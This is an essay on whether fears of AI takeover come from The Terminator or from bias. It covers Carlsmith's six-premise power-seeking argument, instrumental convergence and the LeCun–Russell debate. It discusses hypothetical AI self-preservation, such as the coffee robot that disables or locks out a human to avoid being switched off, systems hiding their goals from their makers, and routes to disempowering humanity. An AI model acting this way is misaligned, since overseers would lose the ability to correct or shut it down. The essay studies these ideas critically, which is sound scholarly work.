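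Other people who take the risk seriously have misdescribed the film in the same way. On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and she made fun of stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris called the scenario of armies of malicious robots a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on his side expects computers to turn nasty spontaneously. These accounts of what researchers believe are accurate, but skluug suspects that some people who give them are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

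The essay also suggests, less flatteringly, that people who warn about AI say the danger is nothing like the film because they know the film sounds silly and don't want to sound silly themselves. This is a debunking argument against skluug's own allies, and it follows the order C. S. Lewis recommended: skluug first argues that they are wrong about the film, then explains why they might be. Skluug thinks the strategy is dishonest and also doesn't work. If a speaker denies the likeness and then describes machines that exterminate humanity, the audience will wonder whether the speaker is hiding something.

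Piper could answer that the screenplay matters less than what people remember of it, and that an audience picturing red-eyed robots with guns will misunderstand the warning, whatever Skynet's motives were. According to skluug, people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are obviously asking about machines exterminating humanity, not about cyborgs. Neither offers evidence of what audiences have in mind, which probably varies. A speaker would at least be accurate in saying that AI risk is like the film except for the hatred, the robots and the time travel.

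### When attacking the film is a straw man

A critic attacks a straw man when he refutes a distorted version of an opponent's claim because the real one is harder to refute. Ridicule of the film can be a straw man, depending on which feature the critic attacks and whom he is answering.

In 2017 Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote an article arguing that AI is not an existential threat. He said an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as vengeance and bellicosity, which no programmer would bother to include. Torres replies that no serious AI expert is worried about an evil superintelligence. This part of Shermer's article is a straw man, since the researchers' argument doesn't require AI to be evil. But Shermer also argued that AI would improve gradually, like most technologies, and that people would have time to see a superintelligence coming. This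 objection has nothing to do with films, and if he is right, it weakens any warning that depends on a sudden takeover.

In both the film and the scenario researchers describe, a machine resists being shut down, so a reason to doubt this in Skynet is also a reason to doubt it in a real machine. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by Zador and LeCun, argues, among other things, that AI never evolved a survival instinct. This argument doesn't attack a straw man, even though the paper's title refers to the film, and researchers need to answer it. They reply that a machine might protect itself in order to finish a task.

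It also matters who brought up the film. Eden complains that critics attack film plots and have even attributed them to authors who had disowned them. But he admits that scientists and philosophers have used films to explain their own ideas about superintelligence. If someone uses Skynet to warn the public, a critic who explains what is wrong with Skynet is answering what that person said.

Some sceptics say they have no better target. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend their work at the AI company Mechanize against people who say it will destroy the world. They complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the AI safety community. Eden, who was on the other side, says his group's enquiry had produced no satisfying results by 2009 because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking.

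Since the argument has no standard text, critics may understandably miss some version of it, but they have little excuse for answering the film when they could always pick a published version. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) answers Nick Bostrom's version. He acknowledges that Bostrom's superintelligence would seem ruthless only because people stood in the way of its objectives, and that it wouldn't fit the stereotype of robots in revolt. He then objects, rightly or wrongly, that Bostrom's whole idea of existential risk is out of keeping with the transhumanist belief in using technology to surpass human limits.

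### Fiction as evidence

When Yudkowsky tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears is a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He calls this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. Writers invent events to suit the story, so stories aren't a sample of what happens in the world. Films about robot uprisings are no evidence of a real one, however many there are. Yudkowsky objects even to using a film only as a starting point for discussion.

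For the same reason, fiction can't count against a danger. In terms of the earlier calculation, *The Terminator* has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, recalls that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention at about the time that efforts to prepare for asteroids were winning political support. The films weren't evidence of how likely an impact was, and it would have been foolish to decide that asteroids were harmless because they had appeared in action films.

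Stories can still distort what people expect. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named one such distortion "good-story bias". People who judge the future by the stories they know tend to overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that make a good story and underestimate the likelihood of others. Sudden extinction makes a bad story because a hero has nothing to do. Film-goers may therefore find it far-fetched and expect a war that humanity could win.

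Bostrom's point is often useful to people who think the public underestimates the danger, but it also applies to safe outcomes. A century in which AI gets better at office work and never threatens anyone would make a bad film too. Good-story bias could therefore make a person's estimate of the total danger too low or too high, and anyone who alleges the bias would have to find out which error it causes.

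Vivid detail can also lead people into the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically engaged woman called Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

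Invented numbers show how the fallacy applies to the film. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of a very capable AI and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that it commands nuclear weapons and uses them. The probability of both is 2 percent. If there is then a 10 percent chance that it hunts the survivors with humanoid robots, the probability of all three is 0.2 percent. If the chance that it then invents time travel is one in a million, the whole story has a probability of two in a billion.

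Ridiculing the time machine shows only that the film's exact plot, put at two in a billion, is unlikely. It doesn't lower the 10 percent estimate for losing control of AI, which includes every other way that could happen. A viewer makes the opposite mistake if he thinks a robot war is more likely than a loss of control in general because he can easily picture the robots. If he has raised his estimate of the danger for that reason, the bias objection is correct in his case.

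The same arithmetic is a problem for researchers. If an argument has five premises, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent, even though each step sounds convincing. A forecaster who relies on such an argument should multiply the probabilities. If the argument fails, that wouldn't prove its conclusion false, because the disaster might happen in a way the argument left out.

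### The idea before 1984

People had expressed versions of the fear of rogue AI for more than a century before *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so the film did not create it.

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Butler signed "Cellarius", appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. It argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants and that people were creating their own successors. Butler's only evidence was machines such as steam engines and clocks. His future machines have "no evil passions" and keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, treating them kindly because they need people to make repairs and build new machines. The only violence is the "war to the death" that Butler urges people to wage against every machine. He adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

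It is hard to know how seriously to take him, because in a footnote he offers the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as an example of a vestigial organ in a machine. Still, 121 years before Skynet, he wrote in the letter that machines might come to rule people without hating them.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Alan Turing in a timeline of early ideas about the danger of AI, and *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as an early source for the idea of superintelligence. They draw on two talks he wrote for BBC radio in 1951, which describe the danger differently. In one, he said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that people would feel greatly humbled even if they kept it subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought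 that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the other, he reasoned that machines would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that at some stage they would take control.

Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads these passages as satire of intellectuals who were afraid of losing their position. He thinks Turing sincerely believed intelligent machines were possible and hoped they would help spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, Turing foresaw a takeover without being especially frightened of it. That would make Turing a weak example of early alarm, but his prediction would also be harder to dismiss as a product of fear.

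I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more explicit about the stakes. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1966) later wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

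Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good was eager for strong AI and too optimistic about when it would arrive. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. An objector could fairly say that Good overestimated AI, but it is hard to argue that he had picked up a fear of it from a film.

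The precursor most like *The Terminator* is Wiener's article, which began as a lecture in December 1959. Wiener had seen reports of programs that learned to play checkers and, after ten to twenty hours of training, could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that a learning machine could find strategies its makers hadn't foreseen. Then he considered a machine that learned when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

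Wiener's machine, like Skynet, is a military computer that brings disaster on the people who built it, but it isn't self-aware and its only enemy is the one its makers chose. It causes the disaster by doing well at the wrong game. Wiener complained that many people had already "pooh-poohed" the danger because they thought a machine could produce only what someone had put into it.

These dates show that the film didn't create the idea. They don't explain why any particular person believes it today, since people can pick up an old idea from a recent film. They also don't rule out the influence of older fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to make a mate for his creature because he fears that their descendants would threaten the human species. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up in anger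 and kill most of humanity. The malicious uprising that Eden blames on Hollywood blockbusters is therefore older than Turing's broadcasts.

The early writers also knew each other's work and some of the same stories. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, who expanded his letter into part of the novel *Erewhon*. Wiener also used "The Monkey's Paw", a tale in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the control of ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction, and said science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Vinge, himself a science fiction writer, suggested that such writers may have been the first to feel the idea's effects. A defender of AI safety who lists four famous names as independent discoveries is therefore overcounting.

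An objector could instead claim that the fear comes from fiction in general. This is much harder to test than the claim about *The Terminator*, because almost everyone who grew up in the twentieth century knew some story about a creation that turned on its maker. The early writers' reasoning is easier to examine. Wiener uses "The Monkey's Paw" to show what can go wrong when a literal-minded agent gets an imprecise instruction. His article would be less memorable without the story, but its evidence that checkers programs had beaten their programmers does not depend on it.

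## The argument for loss of control and where it needs strong AI

Wiener worked from a single example, a machine that learns to win the wrong game. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the worry into six premises and gives each a probability, so that critics can say which premises they reject and how far their own estimates differ. Carlsmith wrote it while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

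His argument is about what he calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have *advanced* capabilities, meaning that they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy. They *plan*, using a model of the world to choose actions that further their objectives. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning that their model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. These are the premises, slightly simplified. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

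By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
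5. This power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith says his estimate has risen above 10 percent. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

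To get the total down to one in a million, a sceptic would have to give each of the six premises a probability of 10 percent. But a much milder bias would matter too, because errors in the same direction compound. If a fascination with strong AI led Carlsmith to overrate each of the first five premises by ten percentage points, the correct total is just under 2 percent. If he underrated each of them by ten points, it is about 12 percent.

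### How capable the AI has to be

None of the premises mentions strong AI. Carlsmith says that an APS system need not be "human-level AI", AGI or a superintelligence. A system that is bad at writing poetry might qualify if it was good enough at hacking. An APS system could also consist of many smaller systems working together. So a critic who thinks AGI is a confused idea still has to answer the argument.

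He deliberately set a low threshold, though, and admits that some of the systems that meet it might not be very threatening. His own preferred threshold is machines that do nearly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is strong AI. The low threshold makes it easier to believe that APS systems will exist by 2070 but harder to believe that they will take over. Readers will overestimate the overall risk if they picture a capable hacking program when judging whether such systems will exist, but a superintelligence when judging whether they could defeat humanity.

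A bias toward strong AI would most obviously inflate Carlsmith's 65 percent probability that people can build APS systems in time. He bases this figure on his own view of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' investigations and by expert opinion, so it is only as reliable as forecasts of that kind. Still, changing it has a limited effect on the total. Halving it would lower the total to about 2.6 percent, and raising it to 100 percent would bring the total to only about 8 percent, if his other figures stayed the same.

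The bias could also affect the premise about incentives. People plan when they run companies or design experiments, and an enthusiast may assume that an AI doing the same work must plan too. Carlsmith thinks such predictions have a poor record. He imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical. No single program is trying to run the company, but together they plan strategically, so splitting up the work doesn't necessarily avoid the danger.

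Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a better reason for doubt in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She asks what kind of goal-directedness people would pay for. She imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy houses or try to become more single-minded. If relentless maximizers are as dangerous as people fear, customers have a reason to prefer the reflex robot, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

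Grace admits there are incentives in the other direction. Someone has to decide what the reflex robot should do in each situation, and many customers would like to hand over that job too. Her argument makes it doubtful that the most relentless systems will dominate the market, but it doesn't show that nobody will build them.

### Instrumental goals and the coffee robot

The argument relies on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else, to get from a faulty goal to a bid for power. Steve Omohundro described several of them in 2008, and Bostrom (2012) built on the idea with two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue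 similar intermediate goals.

The reasoning goes like this:

1. A system has a goal and makes plans to achieve it.
2. Some things help with almost any goal. Bostrom's list consists of staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources.
3. If the system understands the world well enough, it can work out that these things would help.
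4. Unless something in its goal or its training counts against them, its plans will therefore tend to include them.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the 2019 exchange in which he described it. The robot is part of a toy Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect rewards. Its only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off first, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell points out that the optimal plan includes pressing the button.

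For example, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the human intervenes. The robot can expect a reward of 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Even if it doesn't hate anyone and nobody gave it a survival instinct, it will press the button as long as the penalty for pressing is less than 0.01.

It also doesn't need strong AI, since a very simple program can find the best plan in a model this small. But a real coffee machine has no button that disables people. A robot is dangerous outside the model only if it can find or create something that works like the button, and that takes much more capability.

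### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection favoured intelligence in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, and natural selection also built those aims into their instincts. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

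Zador and LeCun also suggest that people easily assume intelligence and dominance go together because humans descend from often violent primates among whom intelligence was a key to social dominance. If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, the connection might not seem so natural. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

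This charge of bias is much better than the quip about seeing *The Terminator* too often, because it comes with reasons to think the belief is false. It also applies to people who have never seen the film. People who argue that clever machines will be domineering because humans are clever and domineering have no good answer to it.

Russell's argument doesn't assume a drive to dominate. His robot presses the button without one, and in the exchange he says that pointing out its absence misses the point. Carlsmith makes the same reply. The argument is that power is useful for achieving objectives, which would be true even if humans were as peaceable as female elephants. Zador and LeCun agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis when they separate intelligence from goals. They think the separation makes AI safe because people will choose the goals, while Bostrom thinks it makes AI dangerous because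 a very intelligent system could have a bad goal.

Ceglowski has a different suspicion, which Carlsmith mentions in a footnote. He remarked that AI believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be following Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, a "quasi-sociopathic checklist," themselves. Ambitious people may imagine that machines would be ambitious, but a list of instrumental goals can be accurate even if its author wants everything on it.

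When pressed about the coffee robot, LeCun gave several answers that don't depend on evolution:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or incompetent not to have a way of adding more safeguards later.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
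- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

His point about the delivered coffee is correct, and it suggests that short-term goals could make AI safer. A system with goals for only the next ten minutes has little reason to pursue a plan that takes years. Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals might well help, but he expects people to want AI that can run factories and companies, which requires long-term goals. Grace is more hopeful, because people rarely plan a hundred years ahead and may see little point in training AI to do so.

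The dispute about safeguards is harder to settle. LeCun compared a machine without them to a car without brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to build. Russell is concerned about the actions that designers forget to penalize. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.05 would be enough to stop the robot from pressing the button. But if the robot can also lock the human out of the kitchen, and nobody has thought of a penalty for that, it will lock the door.

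LeCun, who worked at Facebook, cited the company's decision several years earlier to stop maximizing clicks as an example of correcting an objective when problems appear. Russell answered that this proved his point, since Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both were right, because people do choose bad objectives and can correct them as long as the system doesn't interfere. Facebook's software had no way of planning against the engineers who changed it, but Carlsmith's argument is about an AI that could.

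Zador asked why killing the human would be the best plan, since a robot that killed people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. An omnipotent robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's objection is a good argument against predictions of extinction, but people can lose control of a machine without dying.

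Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun is a pioneer of modern AI, moderated the exchange. He thought it came down to whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving it and Russell wasn't. If so, they disagreed more about how much risk is acceptable than about how machines behave.

### How often power would be worth seeking

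The coffee robot example shows that some goals give a machine a reason to disable people, but not how common such goals are. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the exchange addressed this. Turner thinks both sides should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given what they believe about the AI's objective and situation.

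In a simple example, an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome and the other to a room where it can pick any of three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 75 percent chance that it will choose the second door. If the room offers ninety-nine outcomes, the chance is 99 percent. Being switched off is a bit like taking the first door, so an agent with random preferences will usually prefer to stay on. But the example assumes that taking the second door takes no effort and carries no risk, so it doesn't show that the agent would fight anybody to get through.

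In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices a superintelligent agent would tend to favour if chance determined its desires. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that leave it more options later. He finds no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

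The tendencies can also conflict, as when the choice with the most options is also the riskiest. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow told a commenter that he had no idea which tendency would prevail in a particular decision.

An obvious objection is that nobody will choose an AI's goals at random. A system trained to make a company profitable has much more use for money than an agent with random desires, but developers can also train a system to avoid seizing things. Gallow accepts that this is the place to object, but asks his critics which probabilities they would use instead. That is a reasonable request, because anyone who says that most goals lead to power-seeking needs to explain what "most" means.

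Philosophers have found other gaps. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow finds that an agent will tend to preserve them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, if the robot promotes its goal by making coffee more likely, the account has to specify the baseline for that comparison.

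The most direct criticism comes from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that the case for existential risk requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish that version. Power could be useful to an AI without the AI trying to get enough of it to disempower humanity.

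Grace illustrates the gap with her own wish for some good romance. Taking over the universe would probably help if it required no effort or resources, but it is so difficult and resource-intensive that the idea is laughable. For nearly all human goals, a takeover isn't remotely worth the trouble. An AI might find it easier than she would, but Grace asks whether it would be *so* much easier that takeover becomes the obvious plan.

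Carlsmith's partial answer is that how much power people seek depends on how much effort it takes and how likely they are to succeed. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and usually fails, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A more capable AI would find more of the world's power easy to get. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a partial defence of instrumental convergence, reaches the related conclusion that the theoretical results are more likely to predict how real AI systems behave if those systems have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

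This part of the argument does depend on strong AI. Even if more power would help a weak system reach its goal, the system can expect to fail to get it, so it has little reason to try. Someone who overestimates what AI can do will therefore overestimate how often it will have reason to seek power. The coffee robot example could easily hide this error, because the robot's button takes no effort to use and is certain to work, which is true of few things in the real world.

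### How hard it is to give an AI safe goals

If developers can reliably give AI safe goals, instrumental goals won't cause much trouble. Carlsmith expects two difficulties in doing this. First, developers often have to reward a proxy, something that usually goes along with what they want. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, an AI rewarded for finding the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead. Nobody will notice until it meets a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

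Neither difficulty requires strong AI. Both are easy to correct in a weak system, because people can see what it is doing. They become harder to correct when the AI's work is too complicated for people to check, or when the AI has a reason to hide its goals until after deployment.

Carlsmith nevertheless gives only a 40 percent probability to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones. He thinks that training that punishes visible power-seeking might achieve a lot, and that tests should catch many problems unless a system successfully deceives its makers. He calls such deception a fairly specific behaviour and isn't sure how common it will be.

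Grace doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could produce a future in which the same pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way. A face without a nose looks terrible, but AI programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. If an AI learns human values as accurately as it learns faces, its mistakes may be no bigger than the differences between people's values.

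The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an AI won't *understand* what people value. Carlsmith agrees that advanced systems will probably understand it, but he thinks the real problem is getting them to pursue it. Grace also acknowledges that if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share human values, its actual values could be almost anything.

A bias toward strong AI could make someone either more or less worried about losing control of it. A person who expects very intelligent machines may fear that they will get around every test, but may also expect them to be very good at understanding instructions or helping people check other machines. LeCun, who has spent his career building AI, thinks machines will be much easier to control than people because engineers can modify a machine's objectives directly.

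### Planning without a mind

None of these steps requires a machine to be conscious. In his best-known argument against what he calls strong AI, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies that a Chinese speaker would find sensible, but he doesn't understand a word of the messages or the replies. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for real understanding.

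Suppose he is right, and one of the messages asks how to stop the engineers from shutting down a power station. The reply could still be an excellent plan. If the room also controlled the station's doors, it would lock the engineers out without understanding what it had done.

Carlsmith builds this into his definitions. He describes APS systems as making plans, but he only requires them to do something close enough to planning for that description to predict their behaviour. He defines "strategic awareness" in a similar way. A system has it if it can answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human can, and if it uses the same knowledge in its plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, adds that some systems will be aware that they are AI systems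 and whether they are still in training. A program could store these facts about itself without being conscious, just as a phone stores its own number.

Zador and LeCun ask why a "sentient" AI would want to take over the world, but the argument doesn't require sentience. Someone who doesn't think chatbots have minds can still accept all six premises.

Consciousness does matter to the final premise, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. If the machines that took over were conscious and happy, the future might be less bleak than if they felt nothing. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but still gives the premise a probability of 95 percent. So here alone, someone biased toward strong AI in Searle's sense, who readily believes that machines have minds, would have a reason to lower that figure, and with it the estimate of the danger.

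### From damage to takeover

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith stresses that this is far from the end of human control. A system that outperforms the best individuals won't necessarily outperform whole organizations equipped with the best technology, including AI systems that work as intended. It would need money, computers and probably human help, and people would be trying to stop it. Carlsmith estimates a 40 percent chance that damage on that scale would lead to human disempowerment.

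Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings that kind of power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and a society that lets him use it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, among them. There is no reason to expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to invent better weapons than an entire society.

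This is a strong objection to stories in which a single clever machine quickly conquers the world, but a weaker one to stories with many machines. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating, and Carlsmith doesn't assume there is only one system. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules them. A million copies of a capable program might be more like a society than like Alice. They would still need access to money, laboratories and people's trust, and Grace thinks humans may refuse to give them that access.

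She also applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual could, so by the same reasoning they should already have taken the future away from us. They do cause serious problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end the world. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that they aren't intelligent enough. Grace says that defenders of the argument about AI should then state these differences and show that they are large enough. A fully automated company would at least lack human employees who might refuse to carry out a terrible order.

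Many versions of the argument rely on the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its reconstruction of the usual argument. In that version, humans find it virtually impossible to regain control because the AI has already become superintelligent by improving itself.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, so each further improvement may take more work than the last. A single slow step, such as building new hardware, can hold up the whole process no matter how fast the other steps become. Computers also face physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often brought much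 smaller increases in performance. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, two of its main defenders, haven't provided it.

Grace adds that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology has always helped people make better technology, but this didn't produce a superintelligence within minutes. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show both that the loop exists and that it will be fast.

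These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover, and they seriously weaken any argument that depends on one. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on one. He thinks serious risks can arise even if progress is gradual and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. The six premises could therefore be true even if Thorstad is right about everything.

But the *probability* of a takeover does depend on the speed of progress. If AI improves slowly, people have more time to notice failures in weaker systems and respond with better methods, recalls or laws. Carlsmith agrees but doubts that warnings will always be enough, noting that governments have known about climate change for decades. A critic who accepts Thorstad's conclusion should probably lower the 40 percent estimate for disempowerment, but would need a further argument to bring it close to zero.

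### Whether multiplying the premises misleads

If each of the six probabilities is correct, assuming the premises before it are true, then their product is correct too. But the probabilities are hard to estimate, and critics disagree about whether the method underestimates or overestimates the danger.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises may give too low an estimate, partly because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If each premise deserves 95 percent, the conclusion has a probability of about 74 percent, but a cautious forecaster who never goes above 80 percent will get at most 26 percent. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if researchers built APS systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two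 for such cases.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have really come true. Someone estimating the chance of a complete takeover has to picture a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Safety measures have evidently failed in that world, so they may well fail again, but its governments are badly frightened and may be willing to ban things they would never ban today. An estimate that overlooks these conditions could be too low or too high.

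Some readers object to how the calculation is structured. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for humanity to face catastrophe, when he could have asked what has to happen for it to be safe. If safety requires six things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones did, humanity has only a 26 percent chance of being safe. The review mentions a similar concern from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong than one chain of events. In an online discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter points out that a 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seems like "an awful lot of confidence".

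In the same discussion, Carlsmith replies that refusing to divide a claim into parts is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true. A single overall guess is open to the conjunction fallacy. As a check, Carlsmith recalculated the risk with only three premises, giving them 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this doesn't prove much, because he was already used to thinking with the longer version.

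For these reasons, nobody should treat the difference between 5 percent and 10 percent as a finding. The range from 1 to 40 percent better reflects how precise the argument is. None of this shows that the total is too high or too low.

Carlsmith also has two general doubts about his own conclusion. Detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. And the people he talks to most about AI risk, including friends and colleagues, worry about it, which he expects to influence his thinking in ways that have nothing to do with the truth. He has tried to allow for both in his six figures, but a reader who thinks he hasn't allowed enough can lower any of them and multiply again.

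## Evidence of bias among believers and sceptics

Carlsmith can only guess how much his worried colleagues have swayed him. Other researchers have tried to measure bias in people's views of AI, usually by collecting predictions and checking who made them and how they turned out. They have gathered far more data on when people expect strong AI than on how well people judge its dangers. Several of the biases that each camp attributes to the other sound plausible but remain unproven.

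### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year so they could be compared. Neither man was hostile to the idea of strong AI, as Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both of which took the danger from superintelligence seriously.

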